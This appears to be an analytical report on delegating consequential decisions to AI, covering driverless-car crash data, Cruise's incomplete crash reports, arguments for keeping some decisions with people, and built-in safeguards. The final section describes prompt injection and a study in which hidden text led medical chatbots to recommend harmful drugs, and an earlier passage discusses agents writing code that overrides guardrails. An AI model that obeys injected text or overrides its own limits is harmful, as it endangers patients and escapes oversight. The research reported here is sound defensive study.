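Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, accepts that driverless cars should do no more harm on average than human drivers, but argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that this is only the starting point. He doubts that the public would accept a switch to driverless cars across the US that cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 if every victim were a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. He thinks the public would have good reason to reject it.

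The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows two things that an average hides. Harm may shift from people who benefit, such as passengers, to people who don't, such as pedestrians. And some failures are ones that a competent human would have avoided and the maker could have prevented. Koopman therefore proposes that a driverless car must meet several conditions at once, including defensive driving, obedience to traffic law and no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group. Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. The conditions also cover total travel, because cheap driverless trips could replace safer public transport. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel over 12% further in them, deaths go up.

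This is a strong answer to anyone who treats a lower death rate as sufficient, but, as Koopman says, it does not justify waiting for perfection. It does not always justify a long wait either, because engineers can look for a shared defect, such as running red lights near schools, and correct it in every car. The sensible demand is usually to fix a known defect before release, or to keep the cars away from schools until it is fixed.

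The other part of the reply is that crashes can provoke a backlash that halts testing or deployment. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi dragged her 20 feet to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Cruise settled for roughly $10 million, California regulators fined it for being less than truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Uber, Toyota and Nvidia had suspended tests, and Arizona had banned Uber's, after deaths in earlier crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

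Kalra said in 2017 that a backlash that halted the autonomous vehicle industry could cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right standard probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes a similar conclusion from the RAND report.

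In RAND's two published scenarios, releasing driverless cars early saves 1.1 million lives and waiting saves 580,000. If an early disaster would keep the cars off the road until 2070, and waiting would remove that risk entirely, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 47%. The record so far includes suspended tests, a local ban and a company's closure, but other companies carried on. Cruise's lack of candour also makes it hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the crash itself. The risk of backlash is a good reason to avoid reckless launches and report crashes honestly, but a weaker reason to postpone a system that already performs better than people, unless there is evidence that one failure would stop the whole field for decades.

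### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a type of decision causes 100 serious injuries a year when people make it. An AI system would cause 80 a year if released now, or 40 a year if tested for another year first. If the developer can update the system after release, and learns as much from its use as from testing, releasing it now leads to 80 injuries in the first year and 40 in each of the next three, or 200 in total. Waiting leads to 100 in the first year and 40 in each of the next three, or 220. But if the early version is built into equipment that nobody can update for four years, releasing it now leads to 320 injuries, 100 more than waiting.

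Economic models of AI adoption give a similar result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models businesses that must choose between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting. It finds that faster expected progress can make AI more valuable but full deployment today less attractive, unless a deployed system would receive much of the later improvement anyway. The model concerns profits and does not directly address safety. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) considers a planner who can spend a fixed budget on helping people early, with rough predictions, or later, with better ones. It finds that neither is always better, but warns that the usual focus on accuracy encourages planners to wait.

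Deciding whether to restrict a particular system would require researchers to compare it with people on the same cases, including those where the patient would otherwise have no doctor. They would need to measure outcomes as well as errors, because the Penda results for the two differ so much. They would also need to know how much of the expected improvement depends on real use, how quickly the developer can correct a fault, and who would be harmed in the meantime. If a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, average results from a small trial would not be enough, because the failure would probably not occur during the trial.

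Penda used a method that could also measure the harm a guardrail causes. AI Consult ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, checking their notes and recording its alerts without displaying them. A hospital could run a less restricted system silently beside the one in use, then have experts judge whether each decision that the guardrail blocked or delayed would have helped or hurt patients. This would not show how staff would respond to the advice, though. In the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as those who could not.

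## The case for reserving some decisions for people

The two views so far are mainly about the results of delegation. A third is that some decisions should stay with people even when a machine makes them well and its safeguards hold. Suppose a program decides disability benefit claims with half as many errors as the agency's staff. Someone might still object that nobody can guarantee how it will handle the next claim, that nobody is accountable to the claimants it refuses, or that the agency will struggle to take the work back once its trained staff have left.

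More reliable software affects these three objections differently. It makes the program's behaviour less of a worry but doesn't help the claimant who wants an answer. It probably makes the work harder for agencies to take back, since they come to depend most on systems that rarely fail.

### Behaviour that nobody can guarantee

Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so governments and companies should set precise limits on each use of it. Their example is DBOT, a system they built at New York University to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert, does. One AI agent turns a company's expected growth, margins, reinvestment and cost of capital into a price per share. Other agents compare the company with its peers, vary the assumptions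 and write the report.

Damodaran gives the same answer if he is asked to value the same company several times in a day or two, but DBOT may not. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc could not eliminate the spread. If the average is $100 a share, about one run in three comes out below $93 or above $107. The spread may not matter to an investor who reads several reports, but it matters to a divorcing couple if a court runs the program once to divide their shares.

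Dhar and Sedoc would ask whether each use can tolerate that much variation. They would accept more in house design than in mental health or finance. They suggest that financial products might have to disclose their expected variation, and that AI companions might need age checks, limits on the relationship and a way to detect users at risk.

Variation is worth measuring, but it is different from error. Damodaran may simply remember his first answer, and two equally eminent experts could easily disagree by more than 7%. Variation is also fairly easy to reduce. If the runs are independent, averaging 25 of them cuts the spread to a fifth, or about 1.4%, but it doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. Dhar and Sedoc found that a new OpenAI model, supposedly changed to stop flattering users, also gave more pessimistic answers about financial markets. A perfectly consistent program could pass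 their test and still be wrong about everyone. The DBOT example is a good reason to test each use separately, and again after each update, but it doesn't show that a person should do the valuation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out one kind of system altogether. They work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they sort systems by how much the model controls. (The pharmacy examples below are not theirs.)

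| Type of system | What the model controls | Example in a pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Rewords a leaflet |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | Sends a request to the renewal program or a pharmacist |
| Tool call | How the program uses a function | Chooses the terms for a record search |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how | Searches the record, questions the patient, sends the renewal |
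| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Builds itself a new connection to a hospital's records |

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys, news and research, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. For some, such as efficiency, they found both benefits and risks. For safety, security and privacy, they concluded that risk rises as people give up control. They are most concerned about the last step in the table, where an agent writes and runs its own code beyond set limits. At earlier steps, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the last step can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee, and might design a process that overrides a guardrail.

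In a false alarm around 1980, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Those people could check independent evidence, which someone who sees only a program's own output cannot do. The incident therefore supports human control where people have such evidence, rather than human control in general.

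The analysis is a reasoned classification and does not measure how much risk rises from one level to the next. It is also more about control over software than about consequential decisions. A driverless taxi acts alone but need not write itself new code, so it could fall below the level that Mitchell and colleagues reject. So could a program that renews prescriptions or decides benefit claims. Their proposal mainly reserves for people the power to set a machine's limits. This is narrower than keeping doctors in charge of every prescription, and easier to defend, because a system that can rewrite its limits undermines every other guardrail.

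*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes a related criticism of safeguards inside the model. The fallacy is believing that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. A model can refuse misuse it recognises in a request, but it cannot establish on its own why a company deployed it, what a user intends beyond the words typed, or what other software does with the answer. In the benefits example, the model might assess every claim fairly while the agency used the model's scores to decide whose payments to suspend.

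Singhal compares a model with safeguards to a gun in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but whether anyone gets shot depends on the laws, training and norms that govern the owner. Likewise, AI developers mostly test whether a model stays within boundaries they set themselves, whereas in engineering, safety usually means that society tolerates the remaining risk. Singhal considers safeguards in the model necessary but not sufficient, and leaves open how well they work.

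### Someone who can answer for the decision

A claimant who loses a benefit may want to know why, to have someone reconsider the decision, and to be compensated if it was wrong. A program can print reasons, but only a person or organisation can pay damages or lose a licence.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for it. Singhal draws on this idea, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. A model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for its tests. Saying that the model "went rogue" leaves all of them out. Singhal would therefore have incident reports address who made the decisions, and would require developers who keep their methods secret to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm.

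A doctor who signs a prescription answers for it, so reserving the decision for doctors seems simpler. But the doctor may then take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a *moral crumple zone*. The patient can complain about the doctor, while the company that built the system has little reason to improve it.

Another option is to make the builders answerable. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products and risk losing their livelihood if their work falls below a minimum standard. Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of medical AI tools within months, some in under four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and found none ready for real patients, though hospitals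 were already using some. A licence requirement might have made those engineers hesitate. It would help less with a large model, where each engineer is only one of thousands of people who shaped it.

Answerability therefore requires someone with a duty to explain the decision, reconsider it and pay compensation, but that person doesn't have to make the original decision unless the person affected is owed the judgement of another human being. Many people think criminal sentencing is such a case, which is a moral claim that error rates can't settle.

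### Authority that is hard to take back

According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman warned on a podcast in November 2026 that people might cede control of the future, on purpose or by accident, to AI systems far more capable than they are, and be unable to recover it.

Something similar can happen in a single hospital with ordinary software. Suppose 20 pharmacists handle prescription renewals, and the hospital automates the work and keeps two of them. Five years later, a serious fault appears in the program. The hospital has every right to switch it off, but will probably leave it on because the two pharmacists can do only a tenth of the work and patients would run out of medicine.

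Singhal cites Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a new technology is easy to change at first, but by the time people can tell what it does, changing it has become difficult. The proposed remedy is to start in a small domain, observe the effects, and widen the scope only as understanding grows. This supports handing over authority slowly and keeping enough trained people to take it back. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because people have to use a technology somewhere to learn its effects.

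Authority may also pass to machines without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people think this is inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he presented as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

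### Reforming institutions instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that safety cannot rest on the model alone. They describe alignment, or making AI behave as people intend, as only one of many defences, and they think society's resilience is the most neglected.

Unlike people who would bar delegation, they criticise treating today's organisations, professions and rules as fixed points that technology must fit around. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but not that preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials then delay new drugs, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

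By the same reasoning, before the benefits agency declares any decision off limits to automation, it should ask what appeals process and staffing would make automated decisions acceptable. That seems the right question, but reform takes years and an agency can install a program in weeks. It may be sensible to reserve such decisions for people until the appeals process exists.

### The leaders' dispute of November 2026

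The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters extend the argument for driverless cars, saying that once a machine demonstrably prevents more harm than any person could, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

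Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills reported that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI. His view of automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is mixed, but he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) adds that Amodei would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI systems, and pauses in some deployments while people adapt to job losses.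 Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Commentators disagree about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

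Castro suggests that the executives may agree more than they seem to, and Altman and Amodei have both called a handover of society "a terrible idea". Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards before each increase. All of these executives sell AI systems, so their statements are poor evidence about which decisions to delegate.

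Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is still useful, though many consequential decisions fall between the two. For example, deciding one benefit claim is a task, but a program that decides a million claims by an unwritten standard is in effect making policy.

### When the reserved decision is worse, or not really reserved

Reserving a decision for people can also preserve their mistakes. Suppose an agency's staff decide 100,000 claims a year and get 10% wrong, while a program would get 5% wrong. Keeping the decision with staff would lead to 5,000 more mistakes a year before appeals. Now suppose that appeals correct 60% of the staff's mistakes but only 20% of the program's, because claimants can't find out why the program refused them. Then 4,000 wrong decisions remain either way, and the weaker appeals cancel the program's advantage in accuracy. But if the agency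 made appeals against the program work as well as appeals against staff, only 2,000 would remain, so improving appeals would do more good than reserving the decision.

A human decision also doesn't guarantee that anyone accepts blame. An official can point to the rules, a manager or a committee, and Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in 1996, long before today's AI. Professions have an interest in keeping the decisions their members now make. But that interest is no reason to dismiss objections like the one Utah's medical board raised to the prescription trial, because members of a profession often know most about what can go wrong.

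Even when the law reserves a decision for a person, a machine may make it in practice. A caseworker who signs 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If a program has already made a recommendation, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a written explanation, the program in effect decides most claims. How well people check the program then matters more than who signs the decision.

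### What would justify a reservation

An agency could compare the program alone, staff alone, and staff with the program on similar claims, and count the wrong decisions that remain after appeals. If staff do better, or if the program's rare failures are much more severe or impossible to undo, there is a good case for reserving those claims for staff. The agency should also add recommendations it knows are wrong to the caseworkers' queue. If caseworkers approve nearly all of them, the program is in effect still making the decisions, and the caseworkers need more time, independent information or both.

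The agency could test whether its staff can take the work back by switching the program off for a week and counting how many claims they handle. If they fall far behind, it could permanently reserve perhaps one claim in ten, chosen at random, for staff to decide, so that enough people stay in practice. The agency could also use these claims to keep comparing the staff's decisions with the program's.

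No such test can settle whether to reserve a decision for people when the reason is a belief that a human being must judge. People who hold that belief can at least say what they would give up to act on it. For example, someone who would have judges decide sentences even if a program made half as many mistakes should say whether they would still want judges if it made a tenth as many.

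## Whether harm grows with responsibility: the record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest public record of machines making life-and-death decisions with nobody approving them first. Most of it comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. If harm rises with a machine's authority, it should show up here, since a driverless taxi has all the authority of a driver. (Crashes in cars with driver assistance are a separate matter.)

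### How Waymo compares its cars with people

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Waymo takes its crash counts from those reports and divides them by its mileage, which it publishes voluntarily. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

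Comparing the raw crash rates would be misleading, so Waymo adjusts the human figures. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Dense neighbourhoods have more crashes than quiet ones, so the company also weights the human figures towards the areas where its taxis drive most.

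For the last adjustment, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as dangerous as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

The peer-reviewed version of this work, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* found significantly lower rates than the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployed and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash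 types studied was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Waymo (2026) later extended the comparison to 220 million miles, through March 2026. It reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any injury. The percentages barely changed in the next update, which ran through June. The approximate counts below follow from that update's figures.

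| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and an equally safe fleet could have had nine by chance. Nine against 58 would still be a reduction of about 85%. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. If ten unknown cases also turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 78%. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

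The reduction also depends heavily on the city. Waymo's taxis have between 0.5 and 0.9 injury crashes per million miles in all five cities, while the human rate ranges from about 2 in Phoenix to 6.7 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and the overall figure may not hold in a city with safer drivers.

Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes fell slightly as its fleet grew, from 0.71 per million miles in the March update to 0.67 in the June update. The total still rose, from about 156 crashes to 183, because the taxis drove another 51 million miles. Whether that made the roads more dangerous depends on how people would otherwise have travelled.

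### Empty taxis, bad drivers and hidden helpers

Nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger, according to state data for the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty taxi has no occupants to injure, so this must lower the injury rate somewhat. It probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off are down by the same 82%. Crashes that injure pedestrians are down by 93%.

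Empty miles also mean more driving for each trip. If half of all miles are empty, and a private car making the same trips would have driven no empty miles, then each mile with a passenger takes two miles of driving, and injury crashes per trip fall by about 64% instead of 82%. Koopman's point about trips that replace public transport also applies.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so a driverless taxi could beat it and still be worse than a careful person. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. As a rough limit, if impaired drivers accounted for half of the 58 serious crashes and unimpaired drivers had covered the entire distance themselves, they would have had 29, compared with Waymo's three.

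The record also comes from cars that already have guardrails. Waymo's taxis keep to a limited operating domain and can request information from a remote worker when a situation is unclear. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company enters a new city through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The low crash rate is therefore good evidence for driverless cars with these controls, but it does little to show that the controls are unnecessary.

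### Who has checked the figures

Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. A study by Waymo and one of those partners, the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the difference.

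The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines the crash reports that all driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where no real crash took place, the researchers had 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of these to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

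Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. Their crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

Waymo reports one of its largest reductions in injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS also counted minor crashes, which must explain part of the gap between its results and Waymo's. Waymo's weighting towards crash-prone neighbourhoods may explain more of it. Either way, there is stronger evidence that Waymo prevents injuries than that it prevents minor collisions.

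IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, even though the researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. David Harkey, the institute's president, considers the present data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### Why deaths take so long to compare

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries and doesn't report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Kalra's minimum of 275 million miles without a death comes from RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which she wrote with Susan Paddock. They started from a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car is exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *n* million miles without a death is:

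*chance of no deaths = e^(−0.0109 × n)*

The chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles.

Waymo has now covered almost exactly that distance, over which human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths. That is too few to reliably distinguish a fleet as deadly as human drivers from one half as deadly. The first would have at most one death about 20% of the time, and the second would have three or more about 19% of the time.

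One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At its recent pace of 51 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 578 million around the end of 2027, so it could have a fairly convincing result soon if deaths are rare enough. But Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 96 deaths over that distance, and Waymo would need more than 40 years to cover it at its present pace.

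These distances are only a guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo can already compare serious crashes, because they are roughly 20 times as common as deaths.

Simulation provides some evidence in the meantime. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure that software might introduce.

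### The same mistake in every car

When a US school bus stops and flashes its red lights, other drivers have to wait because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped buses, and in December 2025 the company issued a software recall to fix the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

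Sending the same repair to every car helps only if the repair works. If it doesn't, every car still gets it, and the company may expand its service believing the problem is gone.

In June 2026 Waymo similarly recalled its taxis and paused freeway rides after more than a dozen incidents in closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Some taxis had driven past signs that closed the ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The errors recurred after freeway rides resumed. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

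California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto describes two incidents behind the decision: three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, so they may be among the eight incidents in the recall documents rather than the last three. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and, on 19 November, filed two recalls.

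One of these recalls covers closed lanes and had no permanent remedy when Waymo filed it. The other covers people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a taxi that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall by 6 November. The company's statement that there were no collisions or injuries applies only to the closed-lane recall. Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. That crash may have nothing to do with a shared defect.

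The vehicle counts in these reports differ mostly because the fleet was growing. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) gives a figure for June consistent with Miller's "nearly 4,000". The November recalls cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. The school bus inquiry involves fewer cars, presumably because it concerns those from the 2025 recall.

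The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't reflect any of the closed-lane incidents, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. It also leaves out cases where a taxi passes a school bus without hitting anyone. That figure could therefore stay excellent for months while one of these errors became more common.

Suppose that one closed-lane incident in 100 ends with a taxi hitting a road worker. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, so the fault would injure about one worker a year. Waymo's record on city streets implies that, at its current mileage, its taxis have about 40 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers would. The fleet would still be far safer overall, but road workers would have good reason to object, because they would bear a new risk from a known fault. With ten times as many taxis, the same fault would injure about ten workers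 a year.

California barred driverless taxis from the roads where they kept making the error, but let them continue on the streets where their record is strong. The restriction may itself lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers and those drivers crash more often on freeways. Nobody can yet estimate this effect, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison.

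It will also be hard to show that a new fix works. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days. Even if Waymo returned to the same amount of freeway driving, it would need about two weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen tenfold. Taxis that stay off freeways can't provide this evidence, so the company will have to rely at first on simulation, closed courses or test cars with a person ready to take over.

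### What Cruise left out

All of these comparisons start with the companies' own reports. The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows why that matters. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor crash, and dragged her.

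The manoeuvre that injured her further was itself a guardrail. Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. Every Cruise taxi had the same software, so the company recalled all 950 of them that November.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written report to NHTSA left it out. Its public statements focused on the human driver who had hit the woman first. The California DMV said Cruise had shown officials the video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole recording, sometimes over a poor connection, without pointing out the dragging.

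The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The collision would have counted as one injury crash in a database whether or not Cruise reported the dragging, but only the full account gave regulators a reason to examine what every other Cruise taxi would do after a collision.

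### Data that would settle the rest

Giving Waymo's cars the full authority of a driver has sharply reduced harm per mile on city streets, but the same fleet has repeated errors that would fail a learner on a driving test. A regulator who looked only at average harm would have left the taxis on freeways. Looking only at the incidents might have led the regulator to take them off city streets too, which would probably have increased injuries.

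The most useful new data would be mileage from every driverless car company, broken down by street or freeway, occupied or empty car, and software version. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors and for freeways. They could also see whether an update had made one type of crash more common, which a total over all versions can hide. Smaller groups of miles give less certain results, as Waymo argues, but a regulator could still use them as an early warning and investigate before a difference in crash rates became statistically certain.

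The record of repeated errors doesn't show how often the cars face the same situation and get it right. Eleven closed-lane incidents could mean that the taxis fail at one closure in ten or one in 10,000. Waymo should be able to count the closures from its sensor data, but an independent auditor would need to check the count, given what Cruise left out.

School buses may offer the fairest test, because a camera on the bus would record both human drivers and Waymo's taxis. If people illegally pass one stopped bus in 100 and the taxis pass one in 10,000, NHTSA should insist on a better fix but let the taxis keep running. If those rates are reversed, the taxis should stay off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until the fix works, however few crashes they have elsewhere.

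## Whether built-in safeguards withstand deliberate misuse

Most recorded failures of driverless cars, such as Waymo's taxis passing school buses or entering closed lanes, happened without anyone trying to cause them. Attackers look for cases that ordinary use rarely produces, so the only way to find out whether a safeguard resists deliberate misuse is to attack it. Researchers have done this many times with medical language models and a few times with driving systems, and the attacks often work.

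### Why a model can be turned against its user

Most software separates instructions from data. A well-built pharmacy database, for example, treats anything typed into a patient's name or allergy field as data, even if it is a command. A large language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's rules, the patient's question, the medical record and any guideline the system has looked up as text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that prompt injection works because the model interprets an attacker's input as instructions rather than data.

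Developers can label who wrote each piece of text and train the model to put the developers' rules first. But training only gives the model a tendency to do this, which may hold in 99 cases and fail in the next.

Hostile text is harder to defend against when it contains no instructions. A forged note reporting that specialists agreed on a treatment looks just like a real one. A filter that searches for commands will miss it, and a model that ignored all such notes would be of little use to doctors, because their records are full of colleagues' opinions.

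### Unsafe advice on demand

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a simulation published in JAMA Network Open, tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks for advice and ran each one on each model three times with an attack, in which hidden text was added to the patient's messages, and three times without. The models gave the unsafe or unsuitable recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an attack (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one.

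Five clinicians graded the scenarios by potential harm. They rated recommending ginseng for diabetes as moderate harm, and recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea as extremely high harm. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 extremely high-harm cases (91.7%) and 42 of 45 high-harm cases (93.3%), but it seems to have swapped these two results. It lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, and nine attacks on each would make 45 and 36 cases. The six failed attacks fit this reading, since three involved thalidomide and three involved opioids for a cough, which is listed as high harm. The correct figure for extremely high-harm cases is probably 93.3%.

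The models resisted the most dangerous requests about as poorly as they resisted the others. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers used fabricated evidence for the extreme scenarios and subtler text for the rest.

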